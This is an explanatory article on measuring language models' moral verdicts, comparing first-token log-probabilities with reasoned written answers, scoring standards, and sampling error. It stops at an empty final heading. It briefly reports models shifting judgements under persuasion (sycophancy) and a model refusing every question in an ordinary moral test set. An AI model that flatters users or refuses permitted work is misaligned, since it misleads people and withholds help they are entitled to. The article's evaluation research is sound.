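# Token probabilities and written reasoning as measures of a language model's moral judgements

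## What does it mean to measure a language model's moral judgement?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People now use them for help with decisions in medicine, hiring, law and criminal justice, which often require putting one moral value ahead of another, so researchers have begun to test what moral judgements the models produce. In the basic test, a researcher gives the model a short description of an act, obtains a verdict on it (the moral answer to be scored, such as "permissible", "wrong" or a number on a scale) and compares that verdict with some standard. The researcher scores only the model's output, so the test doesn't require a view on whether the model holds moral beliefs.

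There is more than one way to obtain a model's verdict, and the results may differ. Suppose a woman asks a friend whether her new haircut suits her. He thinks it doesn't, but tells her it looks lovely. An evaluator gives a model this story and asks whether his answer was acceptable or unacceptable. The evaluator can look up the probabilities the model gives to the two words before it writes anything. Say these are 0.60 for "unacceptable" and 0.35 for "acceptable", with the remaining 0.05 going to other replies. The verdict is then "unacceptable", the more probable word. Or the evaluator can ask the same model to reason first and then state its verdict. Suppose the model writes that the lie was small, that it spared the woman's feelings and that the haircut could not be undone, and concludes that the answer was "acceptable".

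Both measurements are correct. The probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35 apply when the reply opens with the verdict. In the reasoned reply, the model first writes several sentences, which become part of the text from which it predicts the verdict. A sentence about sparing someone's feelings makes "acceptable" more likely. In another run of the same prompt, the model might focus on honesty and reach the opposite verdict.

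A readout is the rule that turns a model's output into a verdict. The haircut case varies both whether the evaluator looks at probabilities or written text and whether any reasoning comes before the verdict. These can vary separately, because a model can also write its verdict without reasoning first, which is called a direct answer. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) distinguishes only between probabilities and text, which it calls the "logit view" (a logit is the raw score behind a probability) and the "sampling view".

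### Tokens and log-probabilities

Language models work on tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a number. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that all these models share. The model gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure then picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Only this sampling step is random, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. An evaluator who stops the process just before sampling can see the probability of every possible next token, while the finished text shows only the token that was picked.

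Researchers usually report these probabilities as natural logarithms, partly because the probabilities of long strings are tiny. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. For example, "unacceptable" may be split into two tokens, "un" and "acceptable". If "un" has probability 0.61 and "acceptable" has probability 0.98 after "un", the word has a probability of about 0.60. Twenty tokens at 0.1 each have a combined probability of only 10⁻²⁰. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the same twenty tokens, at about −2.3 each, sum to −46. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the text is more likely.

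Logarithms also make changes in small probabilities easier to see. Partly for this reason, *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) measures verdicts using the log-probabilities of "acceptable" and "unacceptable", along with "yes" and "no". When nearly all the probability is on one answer, a change in the question might raise the probability of the other from 0.001 to 0.01. That difference of 0.009 is easy to overlook, but the natural logarithm rises by 2.3 because the answer has become ten times as likely.

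### Kinds of model

Developers train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given the haircut story, a base model may well continue the story or add a second exam question, since both are plausible continuations. Comparing the probabilities of two candidate endings still yields a verdict. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train a base model further on requests paired with good replies, and usually on people's ratings of its replies. The resulting model will normally answer the question. This further training also changes the probabilities, so a base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it can give different verdicts under the same readout.

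A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its verdict. An evaluator can get one from an instruction-tuned model by asking for it in the prompt. Reasoning-trained models have had further training, typically with rewards for correct final answers, that leads them to work through a problem at length before they reply. Their providers often offer a setting, called thinking mode, that turns this reasoning on or off or adjusts its amount. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compares a model with itself by changing only this setting and keeping the same weights, the numbers fixed by training. Thinking mode does not refer to a fixed amount of reasoning, because some providers cap the number of reasoning tokens while others offer levels of effort.

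If the two methods are combined, by letting the model reason and then measuring the probability of its verdict word, the result does not show how close the case was before the reasoning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which studies language models as judges, points out that the model has by then already committed itself in prose, and the verdict token only repeats that commitment. If the haircut reasoning ends with "so the lie was harmless and kind", the probability of "acceptable" could be 0.99 even if the case was close beforehand.

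### Three standards for scoring a verdict

Evaluating a model's moral verdict requires a standard. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, and 28 checked whether the verdicts were consistent (some did both). The reference answers come mostly from people, either as labels on particular cases or as averages from opinion surveys.

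The best-known source of labels is ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Paid online workers wrote short scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of the voters agreed. The researchers also told workers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. "I broke into a building" is labelled wrong, even though a firefighter might have good reason to do it. A model does better by this standard when more of its verdicts match the labels. *JETHICS* (2025), a similar Japanese dataset, also drops examples on which the evaluators split.

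The filtering makes the labels usable, but it also limits what they can test. If annotators had disagreed about the haircut, the case would have been removed from the dataset, and a high score would not show how the model handles cases like it. Agreement also depends on who is asked. The ETHICS annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the test on everyday morality to annotators in India, their answers matched the labels 93.9% of the time.

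Surveys keep contested topics, such as abortion. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) use the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated from 1 to 10 how justifiable various kinds of behaviour are, and a Pew Research Center survey in 39 countries. They rescale the answers to run from −1 to +1 and average them for each pair of country and topic. The model has to give its own number for each pair. "Better" here means higher survey alignment, which is the correlation between the model's numbers and the survey averages.

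Correlation measures how closely a model's scores rise and fall with public opinion, and it doesn't change if all the scores are shifted by a constant or rescaled. Suppose three topics have survey averages of −0.6, −0.2 and 0.6, and a model gives them −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the model's score for the middle topic is on the acceptable side of zero and the public's is on the unacceptable side. Survey averages also hide disagreement, since a country where everyone is neutral and a country split evenly between approval and disapproval can both average zero.

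When people disagree about the right answer, researchers can still measure whether a model's verdicts are consistent. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, separate questions with an obvious answer ("Should I stop for a pedestrian on the road?") from ambiguous ones ("Should I tell a white lie?"). They put each question to the model in six forms and measure how consistent its choices are across them. Wasson and colleagues test whether a model's choices are logically consistent. If the choices imply that lying is worse than theft, theft is worse than breaking a promise, and breaking a promise is worse than lying, then no ranking of the three by wrongness could have produced them. Madur compares models with one another, and also checks whether a model's verdict on a story changes when the story is reworded or the characters' nationality, race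 or age is changed. By this standard, a better result is one with fewer reversals or more agreement.

Consistency alone is a weak standard. A model that answered "unacceptable" to everything would never reverse itself. Wasson and colleagues state that choices that form a ranking may still come from a process with no moral content. A model that always picked the longer of two sentences as the worse act, for example, would rank them with perfect consistency. Models that agree with each other may also share errors, because they learn from overlapping text. Madur therefore claims to report only "what models do, not what is right".

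### Matching people and being right

The same reservation applies to standards built on human answers, where it is easier to miss. A model that described slavery as acceptable would have scored well against a survey of a society that accepted slavery. The score would have shown only that the model's answer matched that society's views.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite David Hume's distinction between what is and what should be, and place their dataset on the side of "should" because its everyday-morality questions are about what a person clearly ought not to have done. That fits the questions, but the labels record how annotators answered them, which is a fact about the annotators. Surveys are even further from measuring what should be, because they record public opinion. Mohammadi and colleagues prompt the model to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable in the culture concerned, so a perfect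 score would show that the model can accurately report public opinion in 55 countries, but not what it would advise a user to do.

A moral relativist could argue that a model that predicts a society's survey answers has also found what is right in that society, because what is right there is whatever the society accepts. But this argument assumes relativism, which no survey can establish. Even a relativist would struggle to say what a country accepts when its average score of zero comes from two halves with opposite views.

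Human agreement is still useful evidence. If a model approves of running over a pedestrian, the fact that almost everyone disapproves is very strong evidence that the model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence in harder cases. Snoswell and colleagues argue that where reasonable people can disagree, there is often no single correct answer, and that evaluators should then ask whether a verdict falls within the range of reasonable ones. Only 10 of the 69 papers in their review did so.

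How a model arrives at a verdict also matters. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. A model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable underlying basis, and neither a correct label nor a fluent paragraph before it can rule this out.

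### Why the choice of readout matters

Even after a researcher has chosen a standard, the result can still depend on how the model's verdicts are obtained. For example, on 1,000 questions with agreed labels, model A might match 800 labels when the verdicts come from probabilities and 820 when they come after written reasoning, while model B matches 770 and 850. Which model scores better then depends on the method. The method can also affect which values people attribute to a model. If the haircut pattern held over many similar stories, researchers using probabilities would conclude that the model puts honesty above kindness, and researchers using written verdicts would conclude the reverse.

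Ranking models is particularly risky because some providers do not release token probabilities. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude for that reason. An earlier study by two of the EvalMORAAL researchers relied mainly on log-probabilities but asked some commercial models for a direct numerical rating. When models are scored by different methods, a gap between them may be partly due to the methods. EvalMORAAL reports both kinds of score for every model.

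Wasson and colleagues use first-token probabilities throughout, but they don't declare them the model's real judgement. They call treating such a probability as a preference "an assumption" and note that models which elaborate before answering can reach other conclusions. For practical purposes, it is probably better to choose a measure based on how people will use the model than to declare one measure the real judgement. A content filter that returns a single word acts on something close to the direct answer, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets the verdict that follows the reasoning.

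## How is a verdict read from token probabilities?

A language model turns its logits, or raw scores, into token probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To get a moral verdict from these numbers, an evaluator has to choose which tokens to compare and what text to put before them. Researchers usually compare opposing words at the end of a sentence, compare answer labels such as A and B, or average over the digits of a rating scale.

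### Opposed words at the end of a sentence

The evaluator writes a sentence that stops just before the verdict, such as "Telling her the haircut looked lovely was", and looks up the log-probabilities of two opposed endings. The score is the difference between them:

$$d = \log P(\text{acceptable} \mid x) - \log P(\text{unacceptable} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the text before the ending. A positive $d$ favours "acceptable". Suppose the log-probabilities are −2.1 for "acceptable" and −1.3 for "unacceptable". The difference is −0.8, so the verdict is "unacceptable". Since a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, and $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, "acceptable" is a little less than half as probable as "unacceptable".

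The procedure works even with base models. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) applied it to GPT-2 and other small models to test whether their scores vary between countries as public opinion does. The study used two templates, "In {country} {topic} is …" and "People in {country} believe {topic} is …", and completed each with five opposed pairs: always justifiable and never justifiable, morally good and morally bad, right and wrong, ethical and unethical, ethically right and ethically wrong. The moral score is the average of the differences, so pairs that gave −0.8, 0.4, −1.2, −0.2 and −0.7 would produce a score of −0.5. An evaluator has to score the whole phrase, because "morally good" and "morally bad" begin with the same word.

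The templates also differ slightly in meaning. "People in Germany believe abortion is ethically wrong" is a claim about opinion, while "In Germany abortion is ethically wrong" could be read as a moral claim. The scores from all three sizes of GPT-2 had almost no correlation with survey averages. We can't tell from this result whether the readout failed or the models, which had at most 774 million parameters, had learned little about the countries.

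### Answer labels

With an instruction-tuned model, the evaluator can list the verdicts as options (A for acceptable, B for unacceptable), ask for one letter and look up the first-token probability of each. Dividing by their sum renormalises them, so that the two add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(A) = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

The log-probabilities from the haircut example, −2.1 and −1.3, correspond to probabilities of 0.122 and 0.273. Dividing 0.122 by their sum, 0.395, gives "acceptable" a renormalised probability of 0.31. With two options, the renormalised probability carries the same information as the difference $d$, because $P_{\text{norm}} = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. A difference of zero corresponds to a renormalised probability of 0.5.

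The two scores can still disagree once an evaluator averages them over many questions. Suppose four stories have log-probability differences of 1, 1, 1 and −6. The average difference is −0.75, which leans towards "unacceptable". The renormalised probabilities are 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.002, which average 0.55 and lean towards "acceptable". One near-certain answer can dominate the average difference, so it is worth checking whether a result holds under both scores.

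Renormalising also hides the labels' original total probability. In the haircut example the two words had a total probability of 0.395, and the other 0.605 went to replies that began differently. If A and B had probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, the renormalised figure for A would be 0.67, the same as if they had been 0.60 and 0.30. But with the smaller probabilities the model would almost never write either letter, and the label probabilities may not match the answer it does write. An evaluator should therefore also report the total probability on the labels.

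Letters have an advantage over words as answer options because each letter is normally a single token. If the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits "unacceptable" into "un" and "acceptable", the first-token probability of "un" also includes replies that begin with "understandable", which is nearly the opposite verdict. With lettered options, though, a model may favour whichever comes first, so researchers usually ask twice, with the options swapped, and average the results. If "acceptable" gets 0.70 as option A and 0.40 as option B, the average is 0.55, and the gap of 0.30 shows how much the order mattered.

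### The average over a rating scale

A scale from 1 to 7 allows for degrees of approval. The evaluator asks for a single digit, renormalises the first-token probabilities over the seven digits and calculates the expected value:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{7} i \cdot P(i)$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the digit 2, 0.5 to 3 and 0.3 to 4, the expected value is 3.1. If an added detail in the story shifts 0.05 of the probability from 3 to 4, the expected value rises to 3.15, although the most probable digit is still 3. An evaluator who looked only at the written answer would probably miss the change.

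Like a survey average, the expected value doesn't show how spread out the answers are. A model that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 7 has an expected value of 4, and so does a model that is certain of 4. A study therefore has to report the most probable digit or a measure of spread alongside the expected value. On scales that run from 1 to 10, such as the one in the World Values Survey, the first-token probability of "1" combines the two ends of the scale if the tokeniser splits "10" into "1" and "0".

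### Length, frequency and synonyms

A language model spreads its probability over every possible text, not just the options in a multiple-choice question, so a wrong option can score higher than the right one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may well put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", a rare phrase, so a wrong but common word can receive a higher probability.

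Moral words with similar meanings also compete for probability. If a model puts 0.20 on "wrong", 0.15 on "unkind", 0.10 on "dishonest" and 0.30 on "fine", the disapproving words total 0.45, but comparing only "wrong" with "fine" gives the verdict "fine". "Wrong" is also a much more common word than "impermissible", so it starts with an advantage unrelated to the story.

Longer phrases are at a disadvantage because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. Length normalisation is the standard repair. It replaces the total log-probability of an answer $y$ of $\ell$ tokens with the average per token:

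$$\frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Dividing a log-probability by the number of tokens can overcorrect for length. For example, a model might give "acceptable", which is one token, a probability of 0.50, and "unacceptable", which is two, a probability of 0.40. The model is more likely to write "acceptable", whose log-probability is −0.69 against −0.92. But dividing −0.92 by two gives "unacceptable" the higher score, −0.46. The second token was almost certain to follow "un", so it barely changed the total log-probability, but counting it halved the penalty.

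Holtzman and colleagues propose a correction that they call domain conditional pointwise mutual information. It divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral text from the same domain:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For a moral question, the neutral text might be "The act was". Suppose the probability of "wrong" is 0.10 after the story and 0.08 after the neutral text, while the probability of "permissible" is 0.02 after the story and 0.004 after the neutral text. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 1.25 for "wrong" and 5 for "permissible", so the corrected verdict is "permissible", even though "wrong" is five times as likely after the story.

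They compared the scoring rules on multiple-choice datasets, none of them about morality. With the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the percentages of correct answers included these:

| Dataset | Total probability | Average per token | Domain-conditional ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
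| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |

Length normalisation gained almost 20 points on HellaSwag and lost more than 6 on ARC Easy. The domain-conditional ratio won on most of the datasets tested but came last on these two. To check that competition between wordings was the cause, the COPA questions were reversed, so that each method compared the probability of the same premise after each possible answer. Because the scored text was now identical for every option, no wording could take probability from another, and all the methods did well.

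The ratio may not be the right measure for a moral evaluation. It measures how much the story raises the probability of a word, not which verdict the model would give. A model that tends to call acts wrong would look more lenient after the correction, because the division removes that tendency along with the effect of word frequency. If the evaluator can choose the endings, it seems better to pick common words with the same number of tokens, so that there is less to correct.

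The neutral text is more clearly useful as a check. Holtzman and colleagues tested a smaller GPT-3 model, with 2.7 billion parameters, on a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ. The model answered 58.5% correctly with the question included. When they scored "yes" and "no" after the neutral text alone, the model gave the same answer every time and was correct on 62.2%. An evaluator of moral verdicts can run the same test by deleting the story. If the scores barely change, they reflect the verdict words rather than the story.

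Averaging over several word pairs, as Papadopoulou and colleagues did, limits the effect of any one unusual word. If "ethical" is unusually probable because it appears in some stock phrase, that affects only one of the five differences. But averaging can't remove a bias that the pairs share. In English the negative word is often the positive word with a prefix, as in "unethical", "immoral" and "impermissible", so it tends to be longer and rarer than the positive word.

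### Summing over every way to express a choice

Synonyms stop competing if the evaluator adds up the probabilities of all the texts that express the same choice. Scherrer and colleagues built their 2023 survey of 28 models on this idea. They define the action likelihood as

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a question with two possible actions, $a$ is one of the actions, and $c(a)$ is the set of all token sequences $s$ that express a preference for it. If option A is to refuse, then "A", "Refuse" and "I would refuse" all belong to the same set.

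A model's choice may also depend on how the question is worded, so they average over question forms $z$:

$$p(a \mid Z(x)) = \sum_{z \in Z} p(a \mid z(x))\, p(z)$$

They call this the marginal action likelihood. The six question forms come from three templates, each used with the two actions in both orders, and every form has the same weight $p(z)$. The equal weights are a choice, since nobody knows how often users would phrase a question each way, and other weights could change the result.

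For uncertainty they use entropy, $H = -\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$. With base-2 logarithms and two actions it runs from 0 bits, when the model always makes the same choice, to 1 bit, when both choices are equally likely. A split of 80% to 20% has an entropy of about 0.7. For consistency they calculate how far the probabilities under each form are from the average $\bar{p}$ over all forms, and subtract the mean distance from 1:

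$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{z \in Z} \text{KL}\big(p_z \,\|\, \bar{p}\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Marginal entropy alone cannot show whether a model is undecided or changes its answer with the question form, so consistency is also needed. Suppose one model gives an action a probability of 0.5 under all six forms. Another gives it 0.9 under three forms and 0.1 under the other three, perhaps because it favours whichever action comes first. Both have a marginal likelihood of 0.5 and a marginal entropy of 1 bit. The first has an average entropy within forms of 1 bit and a consistency of 1, so it is undecided under every form. The second has an average entropy of 0.47 bits and a consistency of 0.47, so it is fairly sure under each form, but its answer depends on the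 form. With equal weights, marginal entropy is the sum of the average entropy within forms and one minus the consistency, which is 0.47 + 0.53 for the second model.

No one can list every text that expresses a choice, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Some providers also withheld token probabilities, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Anthropic for Claude. Scherrer and colleagues therefore estimated the action likelihood by sampling. They collected 5 replies per question form for each low-ambiguity scenario and 10 for each high-ambiguity one, and matched the replies to actions with a set of rules. They left out invalid replies. If a model gave no valid reply to a form, they entered a likelihood of 0.5, so a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that chooses each action equally often.

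The survey has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios and 680 high-ambiguity ones. GPT-4 drafted the low-ambiguity scenarios, and human annotators confirmed by majority vote that one action in each was clearly preferable. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios themselves, had an older OpenAI model generate more from them, and reviewed the results.

In the low-ambiguity scenarios, most models gave a high probability to the commonsense action. The exceptions often involved games: at least 7 of the 28 models strongly preferred to fake a foul in basketball, deal themselves better cards or take a shortcut in a marathon. In the high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were uncertain, but seven, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, had clear preferences, splitting the probability about 80% to 20% on average. GPT-4, both Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed closely, with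 correlations of at least 0.75 for every pair. All four refused, for example, to help a terminally ill mother end her life. The researchers suspected that training on human preferences had produced the agreement, but they did not test this.

The consistency measures distinguished two kinds of failure among the smallest models. Three small OpenAI models were confident under each question form but changed their choice with the template or the order of the actions. Small models from Google and BigScience, an open research project, were similarly uncertain under every form. These models are all obsolete, so the findings are mainly of historical interest, but the definitions apply to any model.

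### A rating-scale study from 2026

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used the rating-scale procedure to study how far eight models revise a moral judgement when presented with a different view. The 78 dilemmas range from trolley problems to everyday social situations, and each has a seven-point scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B". For seven of the models, the researchers obtained first-token log-probabilities for the digits and renormalised them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not provide log-probabilities, so they sampled 20 independent replies per question and counted how often each digit appeared.

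For GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Max, the providers returned only the five most probable tokens, so at least two of the seven digits were always missing. Wang and Koch gave each missing digit a log-probability of −100, which is effectively a probability of zero. This would distort the scores of a model whose answers were widely spread. They checked that the returned tokens covered more than 99% of the probability on digits, so the effect here should be small.

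Researchers measured each model's answer distribution before and after presenting an argument for another point on the scale. When that point was no more than two steps from GPT-4o's original answer, the model's expected value moved 31% of the way towards it. When the point was four or more steps away, the expected value moved 7% of the way. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46% and 12%. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the opposite pattern, moving 4% for near arguments and 28% for distant ones. An evaluator who recorded only the most probable digit would have missed some of these movements.

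For some models, the probabilities added little information beyond the written digit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most frequent digit an average probability of 0.98, and Qwen-3.7-Max's average was close to 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest average, at about 0.69.

The scores were also sensitive to wording. Wang and Koch had 16 of the dilemmas reworded twice and put all three versions to five of the models. The most probable digit stayed the same across the versions in only 50% of the dilemmas for GPT-5.4-mini, and in 75% for GPT-4o, the most stable of the five. The ranking of the dilemmas by how far a model leaned towards A over B changed much less, with rank correlations of at least 0.87. This suggests that a rating-scale readout is more reliable for comparing cases than for establishing a model's verdict on any one. Scores that depend on correlation, such as EvalMORAAL's, should be less affected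 by rewording than a count of correct labels.

### Which models return log-probabilities?

An evaluator can use these procedures directly only if the provider returns log-probabilities. For OpenAI's current models, that depends on whether the model reasons first. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, don't, so evaluators can't get log-probabilities from either.

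The restriction is older than GPT-6. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 accept requests for log-probabilities only with reasoning off, while GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions always reject them. Wang and Koch's figures for GPT-5.4 therefore describe direct answers, because log-probabilities were not available with reasoning on.

Even requests that the API permits may fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would return the log-probability of the token the model wrote, but that asking for two or more candidates, which a comparison of verdicts requires, caused a server error. One user later succeeded with GPT-5.4 but not with GPT-5.4-mini. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that the log-probabilities came back empty when the reply had to follow a fixed data format, which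 evaluators might otherwise use to get clean labels. These are individual reports, and OpenAI may since have fixed the faults.

Access to token probabilities can also depend on the interface. According to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Gemini did not yet return log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface, which is separate from Google's own. An evaluator who runs a model with downloadable weights avoids this problem and can see the probability of every token, whether or not reasoning comes before it.

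### Estimating probabilities by sampling

When a provider withholds log-probabilities, the evaluator can put the same question to the model many times and count the verdicts. The share of replies that say "acceptable" estimates the probability of that verdict. If the true probability is $p$ and the evaluator takes $n$ independent replies, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

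With 20 replies and a probability near one half, the standard error of the estimated probability is $\sqrt{0.25/20}$, or about 0.11. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, so 10 "acceptable" replies out of 20 are consistent with any true probability from about 0.28 to 0.72. In a before-and-after comparison, both measurements contain error, so the standard error of the change is about 0.16. The standard error is much smaller when the probability is close to 0 or 1, and at 0.98 it is about 0.03.

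Averages over many questions are also more precise. Averaging over 78 dilemmas reduces a standard error of 0.11 on each to about 0.013 for the mean. The 20 replies per dilemma that Wang and Koch took from Claude Sonnet 4.5 are therefore enough to estimate its average behaviour, but they give little information about which way it leans on a single close dilemma.

Small samples are especially poor at detecting rare verdicts. A verdict with a probability of 0.01 fails to appear in 20 replies about 82% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, which has no logarithm, so the evaluator can't calculate a log-probability difference. Samples this small can't detect the changes from 0.001 to 0.01 that Shi's log-probability measure can.

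Small samples also make models look more decided than they are. A model equally likely to choose either of two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy calculated from 5 replies averages about 0.83, and from 10 replies about 0.92, because chance makes most small samples uneven. This variation also makes question forms appear to disagree when they don't. Scherrer and colleagues' sample sizes of 5 and 10 per form therefore bias both measures, most of all for models that are close to undecided.

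How often a verdict turns up in replies also depends on temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the model picks a token. Scherrer and colleagues and Wang and Koch both used a temperature of 1 because the model then samples from its own probabilities. At 0.5, a verdict with a probability of 0.60 against 0.40 would turn up in 69% of replies, and at 0 it would turn up every time. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to GPT-6 to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on, so the evaluator has to accept whatever the company uses.

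Sampling more replies reduces the error slowly. When the probability of a verdict is near one half, a standard error of 0.05 requires 100 replies per question, and 0.02 requires 625. Reaching 0.02 for 78 dilemmas would take 48,750 replies, each with its own reasoning if thinking mode is on.

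## Do token probabilities match the answers a model writes?

A first-token readout relies on the model beginning its reply with one of the answer labels. Chat models often begin with something else, and the label probabilities can then favour one verdict while the written reply gives another. Researchers who counted these disagreements in 2024 found them in a tenth to two thirds of questions, depending on the model.

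### How the labels and the reply come apart

Suppose an evaluator gives a chat model the haircut story with the options A (acceptable) and B (unacceptable), and the model's reply can open in four ways:

| First token | Probability | Rest of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.80 | "acceptable" 70% of the time, "unacceptable" 30% |
| "As" | 0.17 | "As an AI language model", then a refusal |
| "B" | 0.02 | "unacceptable" |
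| "A" | 0.01 | "acceptable" |

Renormalising over the two labels gives "unacceptable" a probability of 0.02/0.03, or 0.67. But the model will write "acceptable" with probability 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.57 and "unacceptable" with probability 0.26, and will refuse with probability 0.17. The readout compares two probabilities that add up to only 0.03, and ignores the replies a user would see the other 97% of the time.

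The first word of a reply can also match an answer label but mean something else. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. In the haircut case, a reply that begins "A white lie like this is unacceptable" would count towards "acceptable" because its first word matches that option's label.

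Instruction tuning can make the opening of a reply almost fixed. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on maths problems the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma4-31B gave its most probable opening token an average probability of 0.995. The twentieth most probable token got about 0.0000003. If a token with probability 0.995 is not an answer label, the probabilities of all the labels add up to at most 0.005. Forcing the model to start with a less likely token hardly changed how often it solved the problem, so the opening seems to have been mostly a matter of style.

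### The 2024 comparisons

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared first-token answers with written answers in six chat models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three models from Mistral. They asked 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys, presenting each question's options in ten different orders. The first-token answer was the option whose label had the highest log-probability, with "refused" counted as an option. To score the written answers, they labelled 2,070 replies by hand and used them to train and test a classifier.

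The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote an answer that differed from its first-token answer 66.2% of the time. The largest, with 70 billion, did so 13.3% of the time. The smallest model refused 51.4% of the questions, which explains much of its mismatch rate but not all of it. The researchers also point to conversational openings such as "Sure", but they don't give a separate count for these.

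Telling the models to start with a single letter lowered the mismatch rate for five of the six. Showing them an example of the format usually raised it. The example ended with "Answer: C". With this example, Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

Opinion questions can't show which readout is better, because they have no correct answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, therefore used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They asked the models to reply with a single letter, shuffled the options, and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is zero if a model gives the same answer whatever the order.

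| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy: first token | Accuracy: written | Entropy: first token | Entropy: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The choice between first-token probabilities and written answers made almost no difference where the two usually agreed. Where they often disagreed, the written answers were more accurate and depended less on the order of the options. Scored by its first token, Gemma 7B did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. It usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the letter of its chosen option was the third token. Reading that token instead made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

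However, written answers can be stable because the model refuses to answer. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in Moral Scenarios, an MMLU subject, so its written answers were perfectly consistent but useless as a measure of its moral judgements. Reading the first-token probabilities would still have produced a judgement for every question. Refusals may also explain some of the consistency of this model's written answers to the opinion questions.

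### Do the results hold for newer models?

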